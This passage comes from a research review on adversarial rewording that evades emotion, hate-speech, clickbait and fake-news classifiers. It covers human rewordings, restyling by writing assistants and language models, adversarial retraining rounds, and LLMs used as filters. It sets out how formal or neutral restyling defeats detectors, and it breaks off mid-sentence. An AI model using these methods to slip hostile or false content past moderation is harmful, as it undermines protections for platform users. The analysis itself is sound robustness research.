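The annotators also saw the original beside the rewording, so they could easily have read the old emotion into the new text. Having people label the reworded texts without the originals would have been a stricter test and given a human score to compare with the classifiers'. That human score might have been low, given the 45% in the 2018 competition.

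### Training on reworded examples

As a defence, annotators also reworded 500 texts from each training set. Sosea and Caragea used these to train the small classifiers with a combined loss:

L = Σᵢ CE(M(tᵢ), eᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ KL(M(rᵢⱼ) ‖ M(rᵢₖ)), with k ≥ j

The first part is the ordinary training loss (cross-entropy) of the classifier M on the original texts tᵢ and their correct emotions eᵢ. The second part is a consistency loss. For each of the 500 texts, it compares the classifier's scores on the successive rewordings rᵢ₁, rᵢ₂ and so on, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

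KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(e) ln(P(e)/Q(e))

where P and Q are the scores for two rewordings and the sum runs over the emotions e. If the scores are the same, the divergence is 0. If one rewording scores 0.8 for sadness and 0.2 for everything else, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln(1/3), or about 0.33. Training lowers this number, which pushes the classifier to give all the rewordings of a text similar scores.

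The printed formula compares rewordings only with one another, not with the original text or the correct label, so a classifier that called every rewording of a sad post "neutral" would have a consistency loss of zero. A text with only one rewording adds nothing to the loss, because the formula can compare that rewording only with itself. About 30% of the test texts needed only one. MPAT, Zhang and colleagues' defence against synonym attacks, avoids both problems by comparing altered texts with the original.

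For OPT-IML, Sosea and Caragea put the rewordings in the prompt instead. Each worked example came with its rewording and a statement that the two had the same meaning and so expressed the same emotion. The table gives F1 on GoEmotions with and without each defence.

| Classifier | Original texts | First rewording | Fourth rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
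| RoBERTa | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.48 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| eMLM | 0.61 → 0.64 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.10 → 0.13 |
| OPT-IML with examples in the prompt | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.15 → 0.19 |

Sosea and Caragea overstate the benefit of the rewritten training texts when they call them "extremely effective". The gains on the hardest set were three to five points, from a very low starting score, and BERT's gain was about the size of the reported margins of error. On CancerEmo, the gains on the fourth rewordings were three to six points. The largest improvement was on the second rewordings of GoEmotions, where OPT-IML rose from 0.34 to 0.41. None of the defences in the table lowered the scores on the original texts.

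As with misspellings, even these gains may not hold against an attacker who searches for new weaknesses. The students wrote the test texts to fool the undefended BERT, and nobody tried to fool the retrained one.

### Hidden feelings and newer models

More recent studies test large language models on emotions that the text doesn't name, but not on texts reworded to evade the models. Song and colleagues describe EmotionQueen, a benchmark on which such models did well with explicit emotion but had persistent trouble with implicit emotion.

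*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) scores each of 28 emotion labels for transparency, meaning how plainly words give it away, and compares the scores with how well models' judgments correlate with people's. Agreement was higher for the more transparent labels, with a rank correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between models and people was 0.47 for the five most transparent labels, which include love and gratitude, and 0.19 for the five least transparent, which include realization and approval. Because the study compares different emotions, it can't separate the effect of words from that of how rare or disputed a label is. Rewording the same text, as Sosea and Caragea did, comes closer to isolating the effect of words.

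A person can also hide a feeling on purpose. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports tests in which models had to identify both a speaker's apparent emotion and their hidden one. All the models did worse on hidden emotion. In Chinese, GPT-5's score fell from 66.9 for apparent emotion to 57.6 for hidden, and Claude's from 67.0 to 48.2. In English, no model scored above 38.4 on hidden emotion.

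In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying what is wrong with it. The colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models interpreted the reply as grievance, but the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. They repeatedly mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt. An anger filter that made the same mistake would miss the polite hostility that neutral rewriting produces.

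EXPRESS, the largest of the new datasets, uses the 2018 method again. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built it from about 33,700 Reddit posts in which writers named their own emotions with phrases such as "I feel". They hid the emotion word and asked 14 language models to supply it. The posts average 259 words, and the hidden words cover 251 emotions, from "happy" to "demoralized".

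They counted both exact matches and looser ones, in which the predicted word has the same ten EmoLex scores as the writer's own word, as "angry" and "furious" do.

| Model and prompt | Exact word | Same EmoLex scores |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, filling the gap directly | 31.8% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 31.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o, four similar posts as examples | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 31.0% | 38.3% |

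Examples helped a little, but step-by-step reasoning did not help. RoBERTa performed about as well as the far larger GPT-4o, probably because it was pretrained to fill in missing words. The 2018 winner had the same advantage, and neither model's performance shows that it understood the situation.

EXPRESS also isn't a pure test of implicit emotion, because a post can contain emotion words other than the hidden one. In one published example, the hidden word is "afraid", but the writer later says "now am scared", which someone trying to evade a classifier would also have removed.

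The models misread posts less often than their low scores suggest. Shu and colleagues gave three emotion experts 213 posts on which GPT-4o's word and the writer's word had different EmoLex scores, without saying whose word was whose. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, and rated the two equally good for five. They split three ways on the other 22. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.21 on the same scale as alpha. When readers must infer a feeling from the situation alone, several answers may be reasonable, and a benchmark that accepts only one will mark many reasonable answers wrong.

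The models often chose a milder word than the writer had used, such as "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified", and this matters more for a filter than their other errors. If a classifier's scores follow intensity similarly, removing the strong words could push a text below a threshold even when the classifier still identifies the right emotion, as happened with the sad post.

There is also evidence that language models contain more information about emotion than their answers show. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), researchers used texts with no words from their emotion lists and at most one plainly positive or negative word. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers instead of its answer, to tell the emotions apart. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a text with a given emotion scores higher than one without it,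 so guessing would give 0.5. The probes could tell the texts' emotions apart even when they read the internal numbers of a small Llama model.

A classifier that mislabels an implicit text may therefore already contain the information needed to label it correctly. If so, training on such texts is more promising than Sosea and Caragea's small gains suggest. But the texts in the probe experiment only had to avoid a list of words, while the students kept changing theirs until the classifier failed.

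## Neutral rewriting by language models and writing assistants

The most successful attacks described so far took skill or many attempts. TextFooler needed hundreds of queries per review, and the students who reworded GoEmotions comments needed training and feedback from the classifier. A large language model can restyle a whole text in one step, given an instruction such as "make this more professional". The writer doesn't need access to the classifier or to know which words it relies on.

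Apple Intelligence, released in October 2024, includes tools that restyle text on Apple's phones and computers, and Microsoft offers similar tools in Copilot. One Apple advertisement shows a user who writes an angry message about a stolen pudding and has the software make it friendlier. A filter may therefore receive restyled text from people who aren't trying to evade it. Limiting repeated attempts doesn't help, because the writer submits only the finished version. A certificate of robustness to synonym swaps doesn't help either, because restyling can also change sentence structure, punctuation and emphasis.

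### Five tools and four styles

In *No Innocence in Styling*, Soumik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how such rewriting affects emotion classifiers, using Apple Intelligence, Copilot and three open language models (Qwen, Llama and Mistral), each with four styles. The examples below are invented for illustration and did not come from any of these tools.

| Style | Aim | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
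| Original | | I am furious that you lied to me about the money again. |
| Rewrite | Clearer structure | I'm furious that you have lied to me about the money once again. |
| Professional | Formality and precision | I am concerned that the information you provided about the money was again inaccurate. |
| Friendly | Warmth | Hey, I think we got our wires crossed about the money again! |
| Concise | Brevity | You lied about the money again and I'm furious. |

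The texts came from DailyDialog, ISEAR and Dair-AI, a set of 20,000 tweets labelled with anger, fear, joy, love, sadness or surprise. The paper's overview lists about 76,000 texts for ISEAR, but its appendix lists 7,666, which matches the usual size, so the larger number is probably too large by a factor of ten. Programs can't call Apple's tools directly, so Soumik and colleagues applied them by hand to what they describe as a balanced subset of 10,000 texts. They ran the other four tools on the full datasets.

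Six classifiers then labelled the original and restyled texts. Five were fine-tuned: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, DeBERTa (a later encoder) and Flan-T5, which writes its answer as text. The sixth, GPT-4o, was given instructions but no training on the datasets.

The main measure is the privacy preservation rate (PPR), the relative drop in a classifier's accuracy:

PPR = 1 − (accuracy on restyled texts / accuracy on original texts)

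If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the PPR is 50%. The PPR equals the attack success rate if every text that the classifier mislabelled before restyling is still mislabelled afterwards. If restyling corrects some of those labels, the PPR is lower than the attack success rate.

The table gives the average PPR on the Dair-AI tweets. The last column gives an automatic "entailment" score, from 0 to 1, for how well the Professional versions kept the meaning of the originals.

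| Tool | Rewrite | Professional | Friendly | Concise | Entailment (Professional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | 29.7% | 49.8% | 48.9% | 21.3% | 0.91 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 32.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 22.0% | 0.93 |
| Qwen | 24.0% | 39.0% | 36.0% | 14.0% | 0.87 |
| Llama | 48.5% | 57.2% | 54.1% | 36.8% | 0.74 |
| Mistral | 46.2% | 55.1% | 52.3% | 37.4% | 0.78 |

Professional had the largest effect with every tool, followed closely by Friendly. Plain rewriting with Apple's or Microsoft's tool had a much smaller effect, presumably because it kept more of the emotion words. Llama and Mistral had the highest rates for Professional but also the lowest entailment scores, so some of their effect probably came from changing what the tweets said.

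The Professional style had a somewhat smaller effect on the other datasets, with a PPR of 37.0% to 54.6% on DailyDialog and 33.0% to 46.5% on ISEAR. Soumik and colleagues attribute the difference to the tweets' more explicit emotion words. This fits the evidence from human rewording, because rewording can remove fewer such words from a text that contains few of them.

### Which emotions disappear

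The appendix breaks the results down by emotion. The table averages the accuracies of the five fine-tuned classifiers on tweets restyled with Apple's tools.

| Emotion | Original | Rewrite | Professional | Friendly | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 97% | 68% | 41% | 45% | 87% |
| Sadness | 99% | 73% | 50% | 54% | 78% |
| Love | 98% | 51% | 39% | 36% | 67% |
| Joy | 94% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 82% |
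| Fear | 98% | 81% | 56% | 52% | 85% |
| Surprise | 100% | 54% | 26% | 37% | 56% |

Accuracy on anger fell by more than half with the Professional and Friendly styles, but accuracy on joy fell much less. Classifiers may simply classify polite writing as pleasant. Dair-AI also has no "neutral" label, so a classifier trained on it has to assign some emotion to a completely calm tweet.

On DailyDialog, which has a neutral label, BERT's accuracy on angry turns fell from 86.5% to 13.9% after Apple's Professional restyling, while its accuracy on neutral turns stayed at 95.5%. BERT probably labeled many of the restyled angry turns as neutral, but Soumik and colleagues don't report which labels replaced the original ones.

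### Inconsistent figures

The appendix also gives reasons to distrust the exact sizes of these effects. The fine-tuned classifiers' results for Apple and Dair-AI are the same as those in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy Against Large Language Model-Based Inference* (Soumik, Hasan and Shahid, 2025), which used only 40 tweets per emotion. Most of the accuracies are multiples of 2.5 percentage points, as expected with 40 tweets. The average PPR calculated from these accuracies for Professional is about 50%, close to the published 49.8%, so the published figure appears to be based on about 240 tweets rather than thousands. With 40 tweets, an accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

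The 2025 study drew its tweets from the whole Dair-AI dataset, in which 16,000 of the 20,000 tweets are training examples. The classifiers had therefore probably seen most of the original tweets, with their labels, during fine-tuning. This would help explain their near-perfect accuracy on the originals. It would also exaggerate the drop in accuracy after restyling, because the restyled versions were new to the classifiers.

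The results for Copilot are harder to explain. Each fine-tuned classifier is less accurate on Copilot's texts than on Apple's, and its gap is the same for every emotion and style in both Dair-AI and DailyDialog (2.0 points for BERT and 4.5 for DistilBERT, for example). Two different programs restyling different numbers of texts would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

The ISEAR tables for Apple and Qwen are identical, although the two tools have different rates in the main results. Allowing for rounding, all 28 accuracies for the Professional style in those tables are exactly 60% or 70% of the classifier's original accuracy. Plain rewriting reduces accuracy by only 1% to 2% of its original value in the same tables, compared with 16% for Apple in the main results.

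Soumik and colleagues don't explain any of this. Their finding that formal rewriting hides emotion from classifiers is plausible and fits other evidence, but the Copilot and Qwen results don't independently confirm the Apple results.

### Whether the anger survives

Even with reliable figures, a changed label would not always be an error, because the restyled message may be calmer. The entailment score can't show whether it is. The score is a language model's estimate of the probability that one text follows from another. "You lied to me about the money" follows from "I am furious that you lied to me about the money", so a version that keeps the accusation but drops the fury can still score high. The published formula doesn't specify which text has to follow from the other. If the original has to follow from the restyled version, dropping the fury should lower the score, but the test was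 not designed to measure emotion specifically.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 angry texts, and restyling changes its label on 50 of them. The PPR is 50%, however readers judge the restyled texts. If readers still sense anger in 30 of the 50 relabelled texts, the classifier has made 30 errors and correctly recognised that the other 20 are calmer. If readers no longer sense anger in 10 of the texts still labelled "anger", those 10 labels are also errors.

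Soumik and colleagues report no test with human readers, so it is unknown how often the classifiers made errors and how often they read the rewritten text correctly. The proportion probably differs between styles. In the constructed examples, the Professional version still accuses someone of repeatedly giving false information, and the recipient might well sense controlled anger. The Friendly version replaces the accusation with a shared misunderstanding, which changes the message as well as the feeling. With Apple's tools, the Friendly tweets had an entailment score of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the Professional ones.

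Here too, whether a calmer version counts as a failure depends on what the filter is for. If it is meant to detect people in distress, a formal version of a desperate message may hide the distress from human moderators as well as from the filter.

### Evasion as protection

Soumik and colleagues also treat restyling as a way for people to protect their privacy. A platform, employer or advertiser could run an emotion classifier on someone's messages without consent and use the results for profiling, discrimination or manipulation. In this view, the writer restyles messages as a defense against the classifier's operator, who is the attacker.

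The missing human test matters less for privacy, because a writer who wants to hide their anger from an employer benefits whether the classifier makes a mistake or the message really has become calmer. The PPR is therefore a better measure of privacy than of classifier error. However, it counts every wrong answer as protection. An employee whose sadness is mistaken for anger has kept the sadness private but may be worse off.

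Hiding a feeling from everyone is also easier than hiding it only from a classifier. Someone who writes to a friend may want the friend to notice that they are upset without letting the platform record it. The rewritten message must then convey the emotion to a human without a classifier detecting it, which is also what someone evading an anger filter wants. The study doesn't show how often the tools achieve this.

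The protection also depends on where the rewriting happens. Apple runs a small language model on the device for simple tasks and sends harder ones to its servers, whereas Copilot runs in the cloud. A writer who uses a cloud service hides the original wording from the recipient's platform but sends it to the company that runs the service.

### Restyled news and clickbait

Misinformation detectors provide a clearer test, because a false claim remains false when rewritten in a calm style. Soumik and colleagues applied the same tools to ISOT, a set of about 45,000 real and fake news articles, and measured how often detectors labelled a restyled fake article "real". This rate was 62% with Apple's tool and 68% with Copilot for the Professional style, compared with 34% and 38% for plain rewriting.

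The real articles in ISOT all come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. A detector can therefore do well on the original articles by learning Reuters style, and formal rewriting removes much of the difference in style. A changed label is still an error if the rewritten article keeps the false claims, but a detector trained on more varied news might make fewer of these errors.

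Some of these figures also conflict. In the main results, Apple's Concise style flipped 40% of verdicts on fake articles, but in the appendix, the fine-tuned detectors labelled an average of 93.6% of all the Concise articles correctly. If half the articles were fake, no more than about 13% of the fake ones could have passed as real.

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) supports the general finding with other data. The researchers had a language model change the sentiment of articles in two news collections. Detectors were more likely to label neutral articles "real" and articles with positive or negative sentiment "fake". The researchers had expected detectors to associate positive sentiment with real news and negative sentiment with fake news. Making fake articles neutral caused the detectors to label more of them "real".

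*Attacking misinformation detection using adversarial examples generated by language models* (2025) describes an attack that breaks a language model's rephrasings into small changes and applies them until a misinformation detector's answer changes. It outperformed other attacks when the number of attempts was limited, especially on long news articles.

Clickbait is closer to emotion, because a headline's wording helps determine whether it is clickbait. In *Emotion-Aware Clickbait Attack in Social Media*, Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026) had Phi-3, a small language model, rewrite clickbait in six styles. The table shows the share of clickbait that two classifiers missed in four of those styles.

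| Version | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| Casual | 19.7% | 1.4% |
| Clickbait | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| Neutral | 36.4% | 10.7% |
| Formal | 53.2% | 14.7% |

(The results name the first classifier as RoBERTa, but the description of the training names DeBERTa.)

The clickbait rewrites serve as a control because they kept the sensational style. RoBERTa still missed 26.3% of them, so about half of its misses on formal headlines may come from rewriting in general rather than from the calmer tone. BERT missed few of the clickbait rewrites, so tone seems to matter more for BERT. Both classifiers missed almost none of the original headlines, partly because they had been trained on the dataset that supplied them.

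A neutral rewrite that gives away the story may no longer be clickbait, in which case a classifier is right not to flag it. Hasan and colleagues tested only texts that began as clickbait, so they couldn't measure how often the classifiers wrongly flag ordinary headlines.

The study's abstract gives misclassification rates of "2.58% to 30.63%", which can look like a rise caused by the attack. The lower figure is BERT's and the higher one is RoBERTa's, and both are for rewritten text. They come from a comparison based on a "curiosity gap" score:

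CG = A(1 − D) + V

where A is arousal, D is dominance (a sense of control) and V is valence (pleasantness), each from 0 to 1. For each rewritten headline, Hasan and colleagues calculated how far its score differed from that of a related Reddit post. RoBERTa missed 30.6% of the headlines with the highest differences and 27.3% of those with the lowest. For BERT, the figures were 5.3% and 2.6%.

The paper concludes that headlines that arouse more curiosity are harder to detect. But its formula subtracts the headline's score from the post's, so a high difference means the headline has the lower score. The neutral rewrites fit that reading, since they made up 28.9% of the group with the highest differences and less than 4% of the other. The result may therefore mean that calmer headlines go undetected slightly more often.

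### Scoring a rewrite with BODEGA

Flipping rates don't show how much of the original survives, so Soumik and colleagues also report a BODEGA score, which combines success with similarity to the original. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, designed it for attacks on misinformation detectors. For each text,

BODEGA = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

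Confusion is 1 if the classifier's answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. A language model trained to compare sentences estimates the semantic similarity. Character similarity comes from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other:

character similarity = 1 − (distance / length of the longer text)

An attack's score is the average over all texts. This score doesn't require choosing a minimum similarity, which greatly affected TextFooler's measured success rate.

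The character term makes the score a poor fit for restyling. A synonym attack that changes the classifier's answer with a semantic similarity of 0.80 and a character similarity of 0.95 would score 0.76. A full rewrite that also changes the answer, with a semantic similarity of 0.90 and a character similarity of 0.40, would score only 0.36, even though it keeps the meaning better. The reader of a restyled message usually can't see the original, so how much the text visibly changes matters little to an evader.

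Przybyła and colleagues tested one program that paraphrases the whole text. It changed 82% of the verdicts on highly partisan news, but its BODEGA score was 0.00. The low score was fair in this case, because the semantic similarity between the paraphrases and the originals was only 0.09. An older paraphraser's failure to preserve the meaning of a news article is weak evidence about current writing assistants.

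Soumik and colleagues seem to have calculated their scores differently. For Copilot, every published score on the emotion datasets equals the average PPR times the average entailment score times the average word overlap. For the Professional tweets, this is 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.81, or 0.407. Multiplying averages can give a positive score even when no rewrite both fools the classifier and keeps the meaning. If half of the rewrites did only the first and the other half did only the second, the product would be 0.25 with perfect word overlap. Przybyła and colleagues' method would give 0, because it scores each text before averaging. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

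### Training on restyled text

The obvious defence is to add restyled texts to the training data. Soumik and colleagues added about 24,000 restyled texts to each of Dair-AI, DailyDialog and ISOT, and 10,000 to ISEAR. They used 80% of each enlarged dataset for training and 20% for testing. Retraining generally lowered the emotion classifiers' PPR and substantially reduced evasion of the fake-news detectors.

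The same rewriting tools produced texts for both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the defence works against a new tool. Soumik and colleagues also don't say whether they kept all versions of a text on the same side of the split. If they didn't, a classifier could have been trained on the Friendly version of a tweet and tested on the Professional version. It might then have matched the tweet to its label by subject alone.

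The training labels are a bigger problem for emotion than for fake news, because a restyled angry tweet may no longer express anger. Two-thirds of the 24,000 added texts came from Llama and Mistral, which had the lowest entailment scores. If many of those texts had lost their emotion, training on them would teach a classifier to label calm writing as angry, and the operator could flag polite complaints from people who never used an assistant. Soumik and colleagues don't report false alarms on ordinary formal text. One remedy is to have people label the restyled texts from scratch and train on those labels.

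A classifier retrained on rewritten messages learns to detect the emotion readers perceive in them if the messages are relabeled after rewriting, but if they keep their original labels, it learns to infer what the writer expressed before editing. Retraining a filter with the original labels to catch disguised hostility therefore also makes it better at detecting feelings that users chose to remove.

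## Large language models as filters, and training on human-written evasions

Soumik and colleagues retrained classifiers on whatever five writing tools produced. An operator can also pay people to find wordings that evade a classifier, retrain it on those wordings, and have them attack the new version. Alternatively, the operator can use a large language model as the filter, hoping it will recognise an emotion however the writer words it. Neither approach relies on a list of synonyms or misspellings. Researchers have tested repeated retraining with hate speech and sentiment classifiers, but apparently not with emotion classifiers. They have tested language models on emotion, but rarely on text reworded to evade a filter.

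### Writing, checking and retraining

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, used repeated retraining to improve a hate speech classifier. Each round has four steps.

1. The researchers train a classifier on the data they have. For the first round, this was a RoBERTa model and 468,928 texts from 11 existing datasets.
2. Annotators type in new texts, both hateful and harmless, and try to make the classifier mislabel them. They see its answer immediately.
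3. Other annotators check the labels, and experts settle disputed cases.
4. The researchers add the checked texts to the training data and train the classifier for the next round.

Twenty trained annotators wrote 41,255 texts over four rounds, and 54% of the texts were hateful. From the second round on, half the texts were small edits that reversed the correct label, for example by changing the target of an attack from a minority to "the local council". Annotators wrote these edits without seeing the classifier's answers. In the last two rounds, they also took inspiration from real hateful posts.

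The table shows how often each round's texts fooled the classifier. "Implicit abuse" is the category that Vidgen and colleagues call animosity.

| Round | Texts | All texts | Hateful texts | Harmless texts | Implicit abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% | not recorded |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% | 40.1% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% | 44.5% |

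(The paper's text swaps the rates for hateful and harmless texts, but only the version in its results table fits the other figures.)

The overall error rate halved, but the error rate on hateful texts, which matters most for evasion, stopped improving after the second round. The final classifier still misclassified 44.5% of implicit abuse, the category closest to implicit emotion, compared with 18.3% of threats. These rates understate the progress because the annotators became more skilled and the later texts were harder.

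Subtler texts are also harder to check. Agreement between the annotators who verified the labels fell from an alpha of 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth. People already disagree about many emotion labels, so using the same process for anger would probably require more annotators per text.

### Evasions the classifier has not seen

To separate better classifiers from harder texts, Vidgen and colleagues tested every classifier on texts held back from each round. The table gives macro-F1.

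| Training data | Round 1 texts | Round 2 texts | Round 3 texts | Round 4 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Plus round 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Plus round 2 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Plus round 3 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Training on the first round doubled the score on similar texts but didn't improve it on texts from the third and fourth rounds. Adding the second round raised the scores on those later texts by about 14 points, although none of them were in the training data. Training on human-written evasions can therefore protect against new ones, but a large collection doesn't guarantee it.

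The second round differed from the first in several ways, so it's unclear what made the difference. Annotators had a list of known weaknesses to try, half the texts were edits that reversed the label, and the researchers gave the round much more weight in training. The later rounds weren't entirely new, because they came from the same project and partly from the same people. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers held back all the texts by certain annotators, so they took about half of each test set from annotators whose work did not appear in training.

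*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides a further check from outside the project. Its 29 tests are based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups, and each covers one ability, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList. Eighteen contain hateful texts and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapts the method to ten languages and includes slurs, profanity and changed spellings, as well as replies that quote hate speech to oppose it.

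Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. The table lists results for the two kinds of text separately where Vidgen and colleagues report both.

| Classifier | Hateful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90% | 48% |
| Retrained on round 1 | 91% | 67% |
| Retrained on rounds 1 to 3 | 95% | 93% |

Perspective caught most of the hateful texts but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The first retraining made the classifier worse on harmless texts, which a test on hateful texts alone would not have shown.

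The final 95% score may be too favourable. Annotators in the second round targeted many of the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests, and Vidgen and colleagues warn that the two may not be independent. They also point out that HateCheck can reveal particular weaknesses but can't establish general strength. The score is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of rewording, such as neutral restyling by a writing assistant.

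### Real sentences and invented ones

People asked to write evasions tend to repeat whatever works. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce this problem in *DynaSent*, a set of 121,634 sentences for testing sentiment classifiers. In the first round, they used a program to search real business reviews for sentences likely to fool a RoBERTa classifier, such as those it labelled positive in one-star reviews. Five crowdworkers then labelled each sentence. The classifier disagreed with a clear majority label in 47% of cases.

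After retraining the classifier on these sentences, Potts and colleagues asked crowdworkers to fool it. The workers succeeded about 19% of the time. The researchers think the classifier had become harder to fool, but they also found that some workers misunderstood the task and others wrote sentences with mixed sentiment, a label the classifier could not give.

In a pilot, some workers wrote sentences from scratch and others edited a real one. Those writing from scratch produced dozens of variations on "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". The edited sentences had a more varied vocabulary and were closer to real reviews, so the researchers stopped having workers write from scratch. An operator collecting examples of disguised anger could also have people edit real messages.

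Retraining raised macro-F1 on the first round's test sentences from 0.33 to 0.81, compared with an estimated 0.88 for people. The starting score is artificially low because the researchers chose sentences on which the original classifier did no better than chance. On outside data, retraining lowered macro-F1 from 0.797 to 0.731 on Yelp reviews and from 0.766 to 0.725 on Amazon reviews, and barely changed it on film reviews.

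Potts and colleagues attribute the losses to a change in what "neutral" means. The older datasets label three-star reviews as neutral, although many contain both praise and criticism, but DynaSent uses the label only for sentences with no sentiment. However, scores for positive and negative Yelp reviews also fell, and the retrained classifier was trained on 490,000 Yelp and Amazon reviews instead of 3.65 million, so either the new definition or the smaller number of reviews could have contributed.

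DynaSent does not report results for a classifier trained on its second round, so we can't tell from it how much human-written evasions improve a sentiment classifier. In the closest evidence for emotion, Sosea and Caragea trained on rewordings of 500 texts and gained only a few points. A larger and more varied collection, such as the roughly 10,000 texts Vidgen and colleagues collected per round, might help more.

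### Language models without emotion training

Instead of collecting training data, an operator can describe the labels to a large language model and ask it to choose among them. Such a zero-shot classifier isn't necessarily more accurate than a fine-tuned one. *EmoLLMs* (2024) reports a macro-F1 of 0.401 for GPT-4 and 0.407 for ChatGPT on GoEmotions, below the 0.46 of Demszky and colleagues' BERT classifier. However, the two studies may not have used the same test conditions.

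Newer models have also done badly on a detailed set of labels. In *Quantifying the Affective Gap*, Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models the same instruction and 1,000 sentences, each with one of 13 labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 0.363 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 0.291 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.0% | 0.159 |

The accuracies don't differ significantly, but each has a margin of error of about three points, so a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. The result is therefore weak evidence for Obiuwevwi and colleagues' suggestion that the models have reached a shared limit. The macro-F1 scores differ much more. Claude's low score implies that its correct answers were concentrated in a few labels, so using it to filter for one of the other emotions would catch very little.

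These figures are far below the 0.823 that a combination of language models scored in English at SemEval-2025, but that competition had five English labels instead of 13, and teams could use training data. The 1,000 sentences have no human score, so it's unclear how many of the models' errors come from labels that people would dispute.

All three models did well on the label "sarcasm" but badly on love, confusion and shame. An operator could send messages labelled sarcastic to a person, but the label doesn't identify the emotion behind the sarcasm, so it wouldn't be enough for an anger filter.

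There is less evidence on reworded text. ChatGPT outscored the fine-tuned encoders on Sosea and Caragea's reworded GoEmotions comments, but the newer models in Firoozfar and colleagues' study missed at least about a third of the coded and indirect expressions.

Language models resist crude attacks. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxicity and fake news, but not emotion. An older attack that used typing errors, synonyms and unguided paraphrases succeeded at most about 1% of the time. But language models can also write natural-looking texts that other language models misclassify much more often. The study used a language model, not human readers, to check whether these texts kept their meaning, and some texts with high similarity scores preserved only fragments of the original. The true success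 rate is therefore probably lower than the published one.

### Asking for reasons first

Writing out its reasoning might help a language model infer an emotion from a situation when the text has no emotion words. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) distinguishes this kind of inference from recognising emotion by surface clues, and points out that it is unclear which method language models use.

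*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) found that GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all did better when they reasoned in writing. The study compared the models with 567 people on 1,280 scenarios that varied what happened and how the person involved would judge it. The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Shu and colleagues, by contrast, found that step-by-step reasoning did not help GPT-4o guess the emotion word hidden in a Reddit post. Reasoning may help more when a scenario supplies the relevant facts than when a model must guess which of many similar words a writer used.

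*Do Machines Think Emotionally?* (Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues, 2025) examined which facts models associate with each emotion. The researchers gave seven models 308 everyday scenarios and asked which emotion each would cause. The models also rated every scenario on 16 questions drawn from appraisal theory, such as how pleasant or fair it was and who was responsible.

In all seven models, unfairness predicted anger better than unpleasantness did. This could help the models detect anger that has been reworded in neutral language. For example, "The information you gave me about the money was inaccurate again" contains no angry word but still describes unfair treatment. The same association could cause false alarms when someone who isn't angry reports an injustice.

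The models' ratings for fear were also close to those for anger and frustration, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn against using such models to detect emotional threats where safety is at stake. The models disagreed about which judgments mattered most for each emotion. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, their average agreement was 0.16 for anger, and the highest for any of the 15 emotions was 0.28, for guilt. Results from one model may therefore be a poor guide to another. The study asked the models about their own hypothetical reactions, mostly to scenarios that GPT-4o had written, so it doesn't measure how well they classify other people's messages.

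### Changing the instructions

A language model's answer also depends on how the operator words the question. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) compared this effect in people and five open language models. Their changes to the instructions included reversing the label order, misspelling a label, using synonyms and adding "be careful".

They collected 100 answers from each model for every text and instruction. For a smaller set of texts and ten instructions per task, they also collected answers from ten people. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the answers to the original and changed instructions:

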